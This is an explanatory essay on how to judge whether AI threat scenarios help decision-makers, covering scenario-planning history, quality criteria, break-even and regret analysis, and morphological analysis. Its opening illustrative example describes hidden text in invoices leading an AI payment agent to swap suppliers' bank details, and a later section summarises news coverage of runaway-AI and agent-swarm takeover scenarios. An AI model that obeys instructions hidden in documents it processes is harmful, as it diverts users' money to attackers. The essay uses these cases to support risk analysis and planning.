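# Judging whether an AI threat scenario is useful for decisions

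## What AI threat scenarios are and how they can be judged

An AI threat scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could come to cause serious harm, from a large theft to human extinction. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and journalists write these scenarios, which can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a short book. Readers use them to argue for laws, set budgets and rehearse emergencies. Some persuade nearly all their readers but don't help a minister or company board decide what to do. Military planners, oil-company strategists and intelligence analysts faced this problem with their own scenarios long before the current debate over AI, and most of the tools for telling a useful scenario from a merely persuasive one come from them.

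### Scenario, threat scenario and forecast

A *scenario* describes one possible course of events, not necessarily the most likely one. A *threat scenario* is a scenario that ends in serious harm and explains how that harm happens. A *forecast* states how likely a defined event is by a given date. An invented example about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) illustrates the differences.

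One scenario might be that by early 2029, most mid-sized firms in one country let AI agents pay their suppliers. Two software companies provide nearly all of these agents, and the firms have reassigned the clerks who used to check invoices.

In the threat scenario, a criminal group then finds that a line of hidden text in an invoice makes one company's agent swap the supplier's bank details for the group's own. On the Friday before a long weekend, the group sends such invoices to 40,000 firms. No clerk sees the change, and the banks' fraud filters let the payments through because the amounts look normal. By Tuesday, £3 billion has gone abroad and several thousand firms cannot pay wages.

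The same worry can be stated as a one-sentence forecast: there is a 3% chance that, before the end of 2029, criminals will steal more than £1 billion in one week through AI payment agents in a single country.

The forecast covers every route to such a theft and the threat scenario describes only one, so the scenario can't be more likely than the theft itself. But nobody can tell from the 3% alone whether to bring back the clerks or improve the filters.

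Academic definitions are a little stricter. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions from the planning literature and counted the words in them. In their composite definition, a scenario is a plausible story about the future and about forces outside the planner's control, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different scenarios. Most AI threat scenarios are presented alone and would fail that last condition. It seems better to drop the condition from the definition but remember it while reading, since a single scenario doesn't show what else might happen. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, uses a narrower term, *threat model*, for a pathway to an existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and permanent disempowerment or dystopia. The payment theft is a threat scenario but is far less severe than that.

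Scenarios are needed partly because forecasts about AI are unreliable. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance, and a later contest in which subject experts and "superforecasters" debated extinction risk for months without converging. The group concludes that scenarios help people find the right questions to forecast, and that forecasts then help them choose which scenarios to plan for.

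### Four purposes

Some writers want to *predict*, so they describe the course of events they think most likely, and readers can later check how close they came. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story of a rapid run-up to superhuman AI, is largely a prediction. Other writers want to *explore a range* of futures, so the spread matters more than any single story. The economist Anton Korinek, for instance, described business as usual and two futures in which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) arrives, one in about twenty years and the other in about five.

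Planners can also use scenarios to *test a plan*, by holding the plan fixed and looking for futures in which it fails. Convergence Analysis describes how Hua and Belfield did this for European competition law, asking whether regulators could still enforce it under different kinds of AI development. Their factors allowed 486 combinations, too many to reason through, so they mostly considered the factors one at a time. This approach misses effects that appear only when two factors change together.

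The remaining purpose is to *recommend a course of action*. The writer starts from an outcome to reach or avoid and works backwards to what people must do now, a method called back-casting. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes workshops at Georgetown University in which participants sketched how the years to 2049 might unfold, wrote policies such as a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements, and plotted when each policy would have to take effect.

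*Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures* (Gall, Vallet and colleagues, 2023) uses a common typology that has only predictive, explorative and normative scenarios. Scenarios that test a plan deserve a separate category because an unlikely one can be more useful than a likely one. The payment theft may well have a probability under 1%, which makes it a bad prediction, but it could still be an excellent test of a bank's weekend staffing. The most likely future is often a weak test because the planners had it in mind when they drew up the plan.

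Other mismatches are common. A set of scenarios can cover the possibilities well but give an emergency planner nothing to prepare. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes roughly this complaint about the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. A scenario that recommends a course of action includes the helpful steps because they lead to the desired outcome, so that outcome is no evidence that the course would work. Some organisations write scenarios mainly because a rule requires them to. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as box-ticking for their public reports, and only some could show that it had changed an investment or a business model.

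The same scenario can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues note in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* that quality criteria can depend on what the knowledge is for. In the rest of this discussion, the purpose is to make a decision about protection against harm.

### Where scenario work came from

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s and 1960s. The word came from the theatre and later Hollywood, which had by then replaced it with "screenplay". According to one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the label, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized making a story rather than forecasting. Kahn's scenarios divided a possible nuclear war into contingencies and steps of escalation,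 so that officials could think about each step before they faced it.

Pierre Wack developed the corporate form of scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s and described it in two articles in 1985. In the tradition that grew from his work, known as intuitive logics, managers build a few contrasting stories by reasoning about causes. They judge rigour by plausibility, whereas other schools use probability. Shell's reputation did much to spread the practice, regardless of what the scenarios achieved there.

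The idea of choosing warning signs in advance, before anyone has a stake in how to read them, comes from intelligence work. After the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American officials found that several offices had held signs of it. During the Cold War, warning analysts therefore listed things an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel forward, and watched for them. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career on this work, wrote its standard handbook in the early 1970s.

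### Five criteria

A decision-maker can ask five questions about a threat scenario. The table applies them to the payment theft, with a banking regulator as the decision-maker.

| Criterion | Question | A pass | A fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | Can all the parts be true together, and does each actor have a reason to act as described? | Firms drop the clerks to save wages; the thieves want money. | Firms hand every payment to agents that they already know to be losing them millions. |
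| Causal specificity | Does the scenario state each step from present conditions to harm, and what makes each step happen? | Hidden text changes the bank details, nobody checks the change, and the filters look only at amounts. | "AI agents get out of control and the payment system collapses." |
| Decision relevance | Could taking the scenario seriously change which option a named decision-maker chooses? | The regulator, undecided about a one-day hold on payments to changed accounts, might now impose it. | The regulator would choose the same rule with or without the scenario. |
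| Falsifiable signposts | Which observable events, fixed in advance, would make the scenario more or less likely? | A yearly survey of how many firms pay invoices with no human check; a steep fall counts against the scenario. | A wave of thefts confirms it, and a quiet year means that the thieves are waiting. |
| Emotional force | How much fear, absorption or urgency does the scenario produce, whatever the evidence for it? | Readers pay attention long enough to examine the steps. | Readers come away more certain, having learnt no new fact. |

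Coherence is the easiest test to apply, since it only requires checking whether a scenario's parts fit together. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) describes consistency as a substitute for empirical validation, because a scenario cannot be compared with a future that has not happened. But coherence is also the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason, because a vague scenario such as "AI agents get out of control" has few parts that could contradict each other.

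Coherence and causal specificity need separate scores. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) combines them in its rubric for AI harm scenarios, which uses a single plausibility scale from 1 to 5 to rate both the consistency of the claims and the link from mechanism to outcome. A scenario with a weak mechanism gets about 2, and one that fits observed trends gets about 4. A middling score could mean a coherent scenario with a missing causal step or a detailed scenario that contradicts itself, and these problems need different fixes.

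*Polyscene* (2026) defines decision relevance precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition. A story is relevant if at least one thing the decision-maker cares about ends with a different value than it started with. In the example for Shell, war breaks out, one side gets fresh supplies, an oil exporter imposes an embargo, and an oil importer's capacity ends low, so the story is relevant. If the story stops before the embargo, capacity stays normal and the story is irrelevant to Shell, even if war breaks out. This test is good at excluding stories that affect nothing the decision-maker cares about, but it admits too many others, because capacity might fall without changing Shell's best option. Decision relevance in the sense of the table also requires that the choice could change.

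Judging a threat scenario by whether it changed a decision is risky, because a scenario that frightens a ministry into wasting its budget would pass the test. Gall and colleagues quote the planning scholar Robert Goodspeed, who holds that influence on decisions should be the primary test. Such influence makes sense as evidence about a planning process, but it doesn't show that a threat scenario made a decision better.

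A signpost is an observable event or measurement, fixed in advance, that makes a scenario more or less likely. Its diagnostic value is how much more often it appears if the scenario is true than if it is false. News of *some* fraud involving AI agents has almost no diagnostic value, because fraudsters try to exploit every new payment system.

Making a scenario more coherent, clearer about causes, more relevant or easier to prove wrong rarely makes it less useful to a decision-maker, but adding emotional force can help or harm. A vivid account of a weekend without wages may get a busy regulator to read on and notice the gap in the filters. It may also lead the regulator to raise their estimate of the scenario's probability, even though vividness is not evidence that the scenario is likely. The level of emotional force therefore doesn't settle whether a scenario is useful, and the reader has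 to ask what effect it had.

### Published lists of quality criteria

Planners have circulated lists of criteria for judging scenarios for decades. Most people start from Amer, Daim and Jetter's *A review of scenario planning* (2013), which gathers criteria from several earlier authors. Plausibility and consistency recur throughout. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) uses a typical set: plausibility, consistency, usefulness for decisions, novelty, and real difference from current ways of thinking. *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, by Önkal and Dhami, studies a method common in defence and security and uses completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. Kosow observes that there is no agreed list and that the criteria are often poorly defined. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks's *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*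 (2025) still found little research on how to establish a scenario's quality.

Coherence and relevance clearly overlap with the five criteria, but plausibility is not among them. The word conflates whether a story is coherent, whether its mechanism works, whether evidence supports it and whether the reader feels comfortable with it. Gall and colleagues report that people use scenarios more when they find them plausible, which is a little worrying if people mean only that they feel comfortable with them. One way to make the term more precise is to base it on evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) derives plausibility from the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points. Another way is to break the story into steps and ask about each, which causal specificity makes possible.

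Novelty is missing too, which is a drawback. Curnin and colleagues included creativity in their method for crisis management, presumably because committees left to themselves prepare for the previous crisis. But a familiar threat can deserve funding more than a surprising one, so it seems better to require novelty of a whole set of scenarios than of each one. Transparency is only partly covered, since a scenario may state every step without showing where its assumptions came from. Conversely, neither of the two lists above includes signposts or emotional force. Companies that write scenarios for their own managers may feel little need for emotional force, but AI threat scenarios reach the general public.

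### The doomsday debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%, and said many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before Anthropic's stock market launch. Hubinger's figure is a forecast, with an event and a date. Axios gave no date for Hinton's or Musk's, and none of the three comes with an account of how AI would cause the harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill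 us all* (2026) quoted the view that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

The Associated Press then collected the scenarios in an overview by Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan, which ran on 23 September as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and a week later as Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). It covers nuclear war, engineered disease, a runaway AI that removes humans because they stand in the way of its goal, and a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. In the same overview, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls these arguments "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit. He may be right about the companies' motives, but that would not settle whether the steps in any given scenario hold.

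The scenarios in the overview differ a good deal in what a decision-maker could do with them. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command and control systems, but that this might change if AI entered the decision chain or gained unauthorised access. This account includes a condition that somebody controls and that others could, at least in principle, watch for. The overview presents the runaway AI mainly through Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. The thought experiment illustrates, as intended, how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong, but it leaves out nearly every step between today's systems and the factories.

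Coxon himself conceded the gap, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, had already made it the main criticism of the post, objecting that Coxon named no project to shut down and proposed no law. A friend of Forlini's who reports on the arts was left asking what to do about the coming apocalypse. The complaint seems right for that friend and for most of the 150 million. It is less fair for researchers inside the laboratories, the readers Coxon addressed most directly. Coxon asked them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, which they can refuse to do.

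## Naming the decision the scenario should inform

Coxon at least presented some readers with a choice. Most writers of threat scenarios address nobody in particular, which makes it hard to tell whether their work helps anyone choose. The first check is therefore to write down the decision before weighing the scenario, including who decides, by when, between which options, and what they would do without having seen the scenario. If no credible reading of the scenario would lead them to choose differently, it isn't relevant to the decision, however likely or well written it is.

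### The decision statement

Officials at a health ministry might read a scenario in which criminals use AI agents to disable hospitals in several regions at once. The ministry could buy manual fallback systems, such as paper charts and printed drug lists, so that wards can keep treating patients without computers. The officials might write the decision down as follows: "Before this year's budget closes, the health minister will either spend £40 million on manual fallback systems or keep the present arrangements. Without the scenario, the minister would keep them." A sentence like "the government must take AI attacks on hospitals seriously" doesn't identify a decision, because a minister could agree with it and still choose either option.

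Naming the decision-maker shows which parts of the scenario they can influence. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a British city considering a district heating scheme, which cannot control the wholesale price of electricity but may control subsidies for solar panels. Similarly, a health ministry can't keep AI agents away from criminals, but it decides how wards work when the computers are down. If every turning point in a scenario is a choice made inside an AI company, the scenario may be useful to that company's board but of little use to the ministry.

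The date matters because waiting is often an option. A minister who can buy the same systems next year at the same price may prefer to wait and see what happens. The date also matters because signposts help only if they can appear before the deadline.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to aim for five options: business as usual, the cheapest acceptable option, a preferred option, and a more and a less ambitious version of it. Threat scenarios often compare a single remedy with catastrophe, which makes almost any remedy look good. Recording the business-as-usual choice beforehand also makes it harder to credit the scenario later with a purchase the ministry would have made anyway.

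Few published AI scenarios name the decision they should inform, so readers have to supply one themselves. General-purpose scenarios are cheaper because many people can reuse them, as Wheatcroft and colleagues point out, but they are less relevant to any particular question. Weaver's *Climate-related Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes planning methods that begin with a decision and the ways it might fail, and use these to select which futures to consider. Officials following this approach would first ask what could make the present arrangements or the fallback fail, and only then look for AI scenarios that contain those conditions.

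A decision statement can also be too narrow. The scenario might reveal that most of the hospitals rent their records software from one supplier, and splitting the contracts might cost far less than £40 million. The officials should then add that option and repeat the check.

### The break-even probability

Whether the scenario could change the minister's choice depends on some simple arithmetic. Suppose that an attack on several regions would cost £1,000 million, counting harm to patients, cancelled treatment and repairs, and that the fallback would avert 60% of this loss, or £600 million. If the probability of such an attack during the fallback's working life is *p*, the expected saving is *p* × £600 million. The fallback pays for itself when that saving exceeds its cost of £40 million:

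*p* × 600 > 40, so *p* > 40/600 = 6.7%

This threshold is the *break-even probability*, the probability of harm above which a protective measure is worth its cost. In general, it equals the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would avert.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same reasoning to three American measures against a repeat of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, would cost $13.5 million a year and pay for themselves if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeded 0.5% a year. The threshold for the programme that arms pilots was 2% a year. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would pay for themselves only if there were more than two otherwise successful attacks a year, a threshold so high that we can draw a conclusion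 about them without a good forecast of terrorism.

Break-even analysis produces a threshold probability instead of requiring a probability estimate as an input. Experts can then argue about whether the true figure is above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating it. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* used break-even analysis for a rule on travel documents at American land borders because the data were inadequate for estimating the rule's benefits directly. British officials call a more general version the *switching value*, the value of any key assumption at which an option stops being worth the money. In a worked example in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project with a planned investment of £2 million remains worthwhile until the investment reaches £2.582 million.

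The ministry can now compare its threshold with the estimates it considers credible. If these run from 2% to 15%, the threshold lies inside the range. An official who believes 2% expects the fallback to save £12 million, much less than it costs, while an official who believes 15% expects it to save £90 million. A scenario that gave officials good reason to move from one end of the range towards the other could change the decision, so it is worth the ministry's time.

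If the credible estimates run from 20% to 40%, the expected saving is between £120 million and £240 million, and everyone should favour buying. The scenario then adds nothing to this decision, even though a 40% chance of disaster is much more alarming than a 2% chance. The ministry already has its answer and would do better to spend its time installing the fallback. The scenario also adds nothing if every credible estimate is below 6.7%, because then nobody should buy.

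A credible range should rest on something besides the story, such as records of past attacks or separate estimates for each step, which a reader can multiply together. Otherwise, vividness alone could raise the upper estimate from 5% to 15% and make the scenario appear relevant to the decision.

A scenario can also change the choice without changing anybody's estimate of *p*. It might describe an outage so long that staff could not keep up with the paperwork and the fallback averted only 30% of the loss. The break-even probability would then double to 13.3%. If the scenario instead showed that the loss would be £2,000 million, the break-even probability would halve to 3.3%. Forecasts of attacks do not contain this kind of information, and providing it may be where a detailed scenario helps most.

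The arithmetic has limits. It treats a 10% chance of losing £1,000 million as being as bad as a certain loss of £100 million. Stewart and Mueller defend this for governments, which can absorb losses that would ruin a household, but a minister who thinks a wave of deaths is worse than its average cost suggests should accept a lower threshold. Attackers may also adapt. HM Treasury asks officials to count effects on society as a whole, and if the fallback only diverted the criminals to ambulance dispatch, the country would gain less than the hospitals.

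### Choosing by regret

Suppose the officials can't agree on any range of probabilities. They can still list what might happen and work out what each option would cost in each case. To make the choice less trivial, we can add a third option, a £200 million rebuild of the hospitals' computer systems that would avert 90% of the loss from an attack. We can also add a smaller attack that hits one region and causes a £100 million loss.

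The table gives total costs in millions of pounds, counting both the measure and the remaining loss. For example, the fallback costs £40 million and leaves 40% of the damage, so its total cost in a multi-region attack is 40 + 400 = 440. The figures in brackets are *regrets*, the difference between an option's cost in a given case and the cost of the best option for that case.

| Option | No attack | One-region attack | Multi-region attack | Maximum regret |
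|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (20) | 1,000 (700) | 700 |
| Manual fallback | 40 (40) | 80 (0) | 440 (140) | 140 |
| Rebuild | 200 (200) | 210 (130) | 300 (0) | 200 |

If the minister does nothing and a multi-region attack follows, the cost is £1,000 million. The rebuild would have kept it to £300 million, so the regret is £700 million. If the minister pays for the rebuild and no attack comes, the regret is £200 million. With the fallback, the regret never exceeds £140 million. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the minister chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the fallback, without having to estimate the probability of an attack.

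Another rule, *max-min*, selects the option with the best worst case. Here it favours the rebuild, whose worst outcome costs £300 million, compared with £440 million for the fallback. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link climate and the economy, finds that max-min choices are often too conservative. In the hospital table, for example, max-min ignores the £200 million that the ministry would waste if no attack came.

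Officials can use regret for some uncertainties and probabilities for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain quantities that have agreed probabilities, keeps the rival models of climate and economy separate, and selects the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across those models. The health ministry could likewise use past outages to estimate probabilities for repair times without assigning one to the attack.

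The most extreme column can settle the result of a minimax regret analysis, which is a serious weakness when the method is applied to threat scenarios. If the loss from a multi-region attack is *L*, the fallback's regret in that column is 0.3*L* − 160. This reaches 200, the rebuild's maximum regret, when *L* is £1,200 million. A writer who made the attack a little more than 20% costlier would shift the recommendation from the £40 million fallback to the £200 million rebuild, without any evidence that an attack was likely. Anyone who uses a regret table should find the loss at which the recommendation changes, and check the loss estimate with particular care if it is close to that figure.

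### Robust decision making and scenario discovery

A small table works for three options and three cases, but the success of a real plan can depend on dozens of factors, and people may disagree about how they affect one another. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations where the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

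*Robust decision making*, developed largely at RAND, is a method for such situations. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan and build a computer model of the factors that could affect it. For the hospital fallback, these might include the number of regions attacked, the length of the outage, the time of year and the share of staff who have practised working on paper. They run the model thousands of times with different combinations of values and mark the runs in which the plan misses its goals. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test the new version the same way. They want a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, even if another would do better in the one that seems most likely.

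*Scenario discovery* is the search for what a plan's failures have in common. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as using algorithms to identify sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. A scenario in this sense is a region of possible futures in which a plan fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) adopts the same definition and evaluates the resulting scenarios through experiments and interviews with decision-makers. These scenarios are relevant to a decision from the start, whereas a striking story about AI may not affect anyone's plan. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture that draws on a 2010 article by Bryant and Lempert, lists the complaints that people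 often see traditional scenarios as arbitrary or biased and that it is hard to know in advance which few will matter for a policy.

The usual algorithm starts with all the model runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one factor's range, choosing cuts that raise the concentration of failures in the runs that remain. The result is a "box", such as "outages longer than two weeks, in winter, with few trained staff". Bryant and Lempert judged a box by its *coverage*, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its *density*, the share of runs inside it that are failures.

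EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, applies the procedure to 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%. But it misses the other 44, so its coverage is only 51%. The box also restricts six factors at once, which is a lot for a minister to remember. Analysts can usually gain coverage by widening a box, but this also lets in runs where the plan succeeds. Lempert (2016) plots this trade-off for "25×25", a proposal for renewable sources to supply a quarter of American energy by 2025. There are separate curves for describing the high-cost cases with one, two, three or any number of factors, because a scenario also has to be simple enough to interpret.

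The two measures are helpful even for a scenario written by hand. Detailed AI stories tend to resemble a small, dense box. If events went exactly as described, the fallback would fail, but the story may leave out most of the other ways it could fail. A ministry that prepared only for that story would have little protection. A vague story has the opposite problem, because it covers nearly every failure but also many futures in which the plan works well.

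Without a usable model, planners can do something similar by hand. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* applies ideas from robust decision making to 28 AI crises, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. The researchers listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. They then ranked these abilities under five decision rules. One rule counted only abilities that help without backfiring, and another considered only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. If a fuller study found the same pattern, governments could start with coordination before they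 agreed on how likely each crisis was. The pilot can't establish that, because the researchers supplied the ratings themselves and rated each ability at most twice.

### The dispute over attaching probabilities

Planners have argued for half a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the dispute to the founders of the field. Kahn saw no value in probabilities, and Wack opposed them at Shell because they made stories look like the forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. At General Electric, Ian Wilson's team assigned rough probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market, but Wilson stopped doing so after moving to the research institute SRI International. Analysts at the Battelle Memorial Institute, by contrast, described a future with up to 24 factors, gave each possible outcome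 a starting probability, and used software to adjust the numbers according to how experts thought the outcomes affected one another. Millett worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with this method, so he is a party to the dispute he describes.

Probabilities are needed largely for deciding how to spend money. Convergence Analysis observes that most strategies succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are likelier. The need is greatest when the options protect against different threats. Stewart and Mueller could rank cockpit barriers above air marshals without knowing the chance of a hijacking, because that chance is the same for both measures. But a health minister choosing between hospital fallbacks and a stockpile of antiviral drugs has to consider how likely each threat is. If the minister compared regrets without some weighting for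 likelihood, the money would tend to go to whichever threat had the larger imagined loss.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from weighting scenarios. Millett found that executives drift towards the scenarios that interest them, often because of wishful thinking, and that asking for probabilities makes them state their assumptions. Choosing which scenarios to write also weights them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios used for emergency preparedness concerned terrorism, which tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. The researchers leave probabilities out of their own method but acknowledge that the mix of scenarios then acts as an implicit weighting. They also acknowledge, in what seems a large concession to those who favour probabilities, that the method yields only a rough order of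 priorities and cannot settle how a government should divide its resources.

Opponents reply that under deep uncertainty there is no basis for the probabilities. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, urged climate researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Practitioners in Wack's tradition add that teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on its probability. Even HM Treasury, which is comfortable with expected values, warns that estimating probabilities for scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy".

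There is also the logical objection, noted by Wheatcroft and colleagues, that probabilities are ill-defined when a set of scenarios doesn't cover everything that could happen. Three or four stories about AI never do. This is a good reason not to divide 100% among the stories, but a weaker reason not to estimate the chance of an event, since hospitals in several regions either will or will not go down at the same time, whichever stories anyone has written.

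Ranking threats by likelihood can mislead, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* uses two British examples to argue against planning by prediction. Pandemic influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The national assessment also leaves out risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so one doubtful estimate can exclude a threat entirely. The influenza example seems to be weaker evidence against prediction than it first appears, because officials were right that a pandemic was likely. Their mistake was to prepare for one narrow version of it, which they could also have done without estimating any probabilities.

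In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) found no significant difference between the values participants assigned to future developments under the labels "probable" and "plausible". Only the label "surprising" produced more extreme values. This weakens a common argument for leaving probabilities out, which is that people think more broadly when asked what is plausible than when asked what is probable. Planners who want to stretch people's thinking would apparently do better to ask for surprises than to leave out probabilities.

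Millett's answer is that probabilities suit organisations with the time, the budget and a taste for quantitative methods. That may do for a company exploring its markets, but a ministry has to spend its £40 million on something, whether or not its officials like quantitative methods. Choosing the fallback over the rebuild already implies a rough view of the odds. Leaving smaller attacks aside, the rebuild costs £160 million more than the fallback and averts a further £300 million in losses from a multi-region attack. The fallback therefore has the lowest average cost of the three options only if the chance of such an attack is between 6.7% and about 53%.

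The width of that range partly supports the sceptics, because the ministry can choose well without a precise number. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) proposes using cost-benefit analysis to start from the full range of views, find which of them would change the ranking of the options, and look for actions that hold up across the rest. Two officials who put the chance of an attack at 9% and 30% disagree widely but can still agree on the same purchase. Estimates of 5% and 9% would lead them to different choices, so they would have to settle the disagreement before the budget closes. When scenarios are published without likelihoods, as the British government's were, readers have to make this comparison themselves.

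## Checking that the parts of the scenario fit together

A scenario that contradicts itself can't happen as written, so it gives an official no reason to raise an estimate from 5% to 9%. The facts may conflict, as when every bank disconnects its payment system in spring and thieves empty all the banks online in summer. The behaviour may also make no sense, as when a government abandons a lead in AI that it spent years building and the writer doesn't explain why. Readers usually catch these problems in a one-page story but miss them in longer ones, because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of factors.

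Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, calculates that ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways and, with three possible values each, form 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can keep track of about seven interacting items at once, and later research suggests the limit is lower. Herman Kahn nonetheless preferred to write scenarios without formal methods, which he thought got in the way of imagination. He may have been right about writing scenarios, but a table works better than unaided judgment for checking a finished one.

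### Morphological analysis

*Morphological analysis* is a way of listing every combination of factors and discarding those that can't exist. Tom Ritchey, who has used it for Swedish defence and rescue agencies, explains the steps in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022). Analysts choose the factors that matter most and list the values each could take. One value from each factor makes a combination, so seven factors with six values each give 6⁷, or 279,936, combinations. That is too many to read, so analysts compare the values two at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same world. If not, they strike out every combination that contains the pair, which can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

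Checking values in pairs saves work because there are far fewer pairs than combinations. If there are *N* factors with *v* values each, there are *v*ᴺ combinations but only ½*N*(*N* − 1)*v*² pairs. Ritchey (2015) works this out for different sizes in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. With eight factors and four values each, 448 comparisons are enough to sort 65,536 combinations.

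Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a model of Sweden's bomb-shelter programme in the 1990s, one policy was to build shelters only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone the same quality of shelter. An AI scenario would fail in the same way if only three companies could run the most capable models and anyone could also download them. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world. A disaster plan can't combine earthquakes with a strategy of preventing them, because nobody yet knows how to do that. Ritchey also lets analysts strike out pairs they consider undesirable, as long as they label those pairs clearly. That makes sense when designing a policy, but it seems a mistake for threat scenarios, which are meant to find outcomes that nobody would choose.

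Checking values in pairs can miss a contradiction among three or more. For example, a ministry might be able to afford any two of three programmes but not all three, and every pair would still pass. Analysts can also rule out combinations that could have occurred. This may happen when two factors affect each other only through a third, but analysts also ban a pair of their values directly. Ritchey therefore advises asking whether the link between each pair of factors is direct.

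### How the British government got from 32 futures to five

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) describes how the British Government Office for Science applied this method to AI in 2023. The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each factor, they wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. Access, for example, would either lie mainly with big technology firms or extend to start-ups and users of open-source models. The team conceded that allowing only two outcomes per factor was unrealistic, but it limited the number of combinations to 2⁵, or 32.

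The team then tested each outcome against every outcome of the other four factors (40 pairs in all) and dropped the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted on them to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to write up. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, also used morphological analysis in preparing five AI scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

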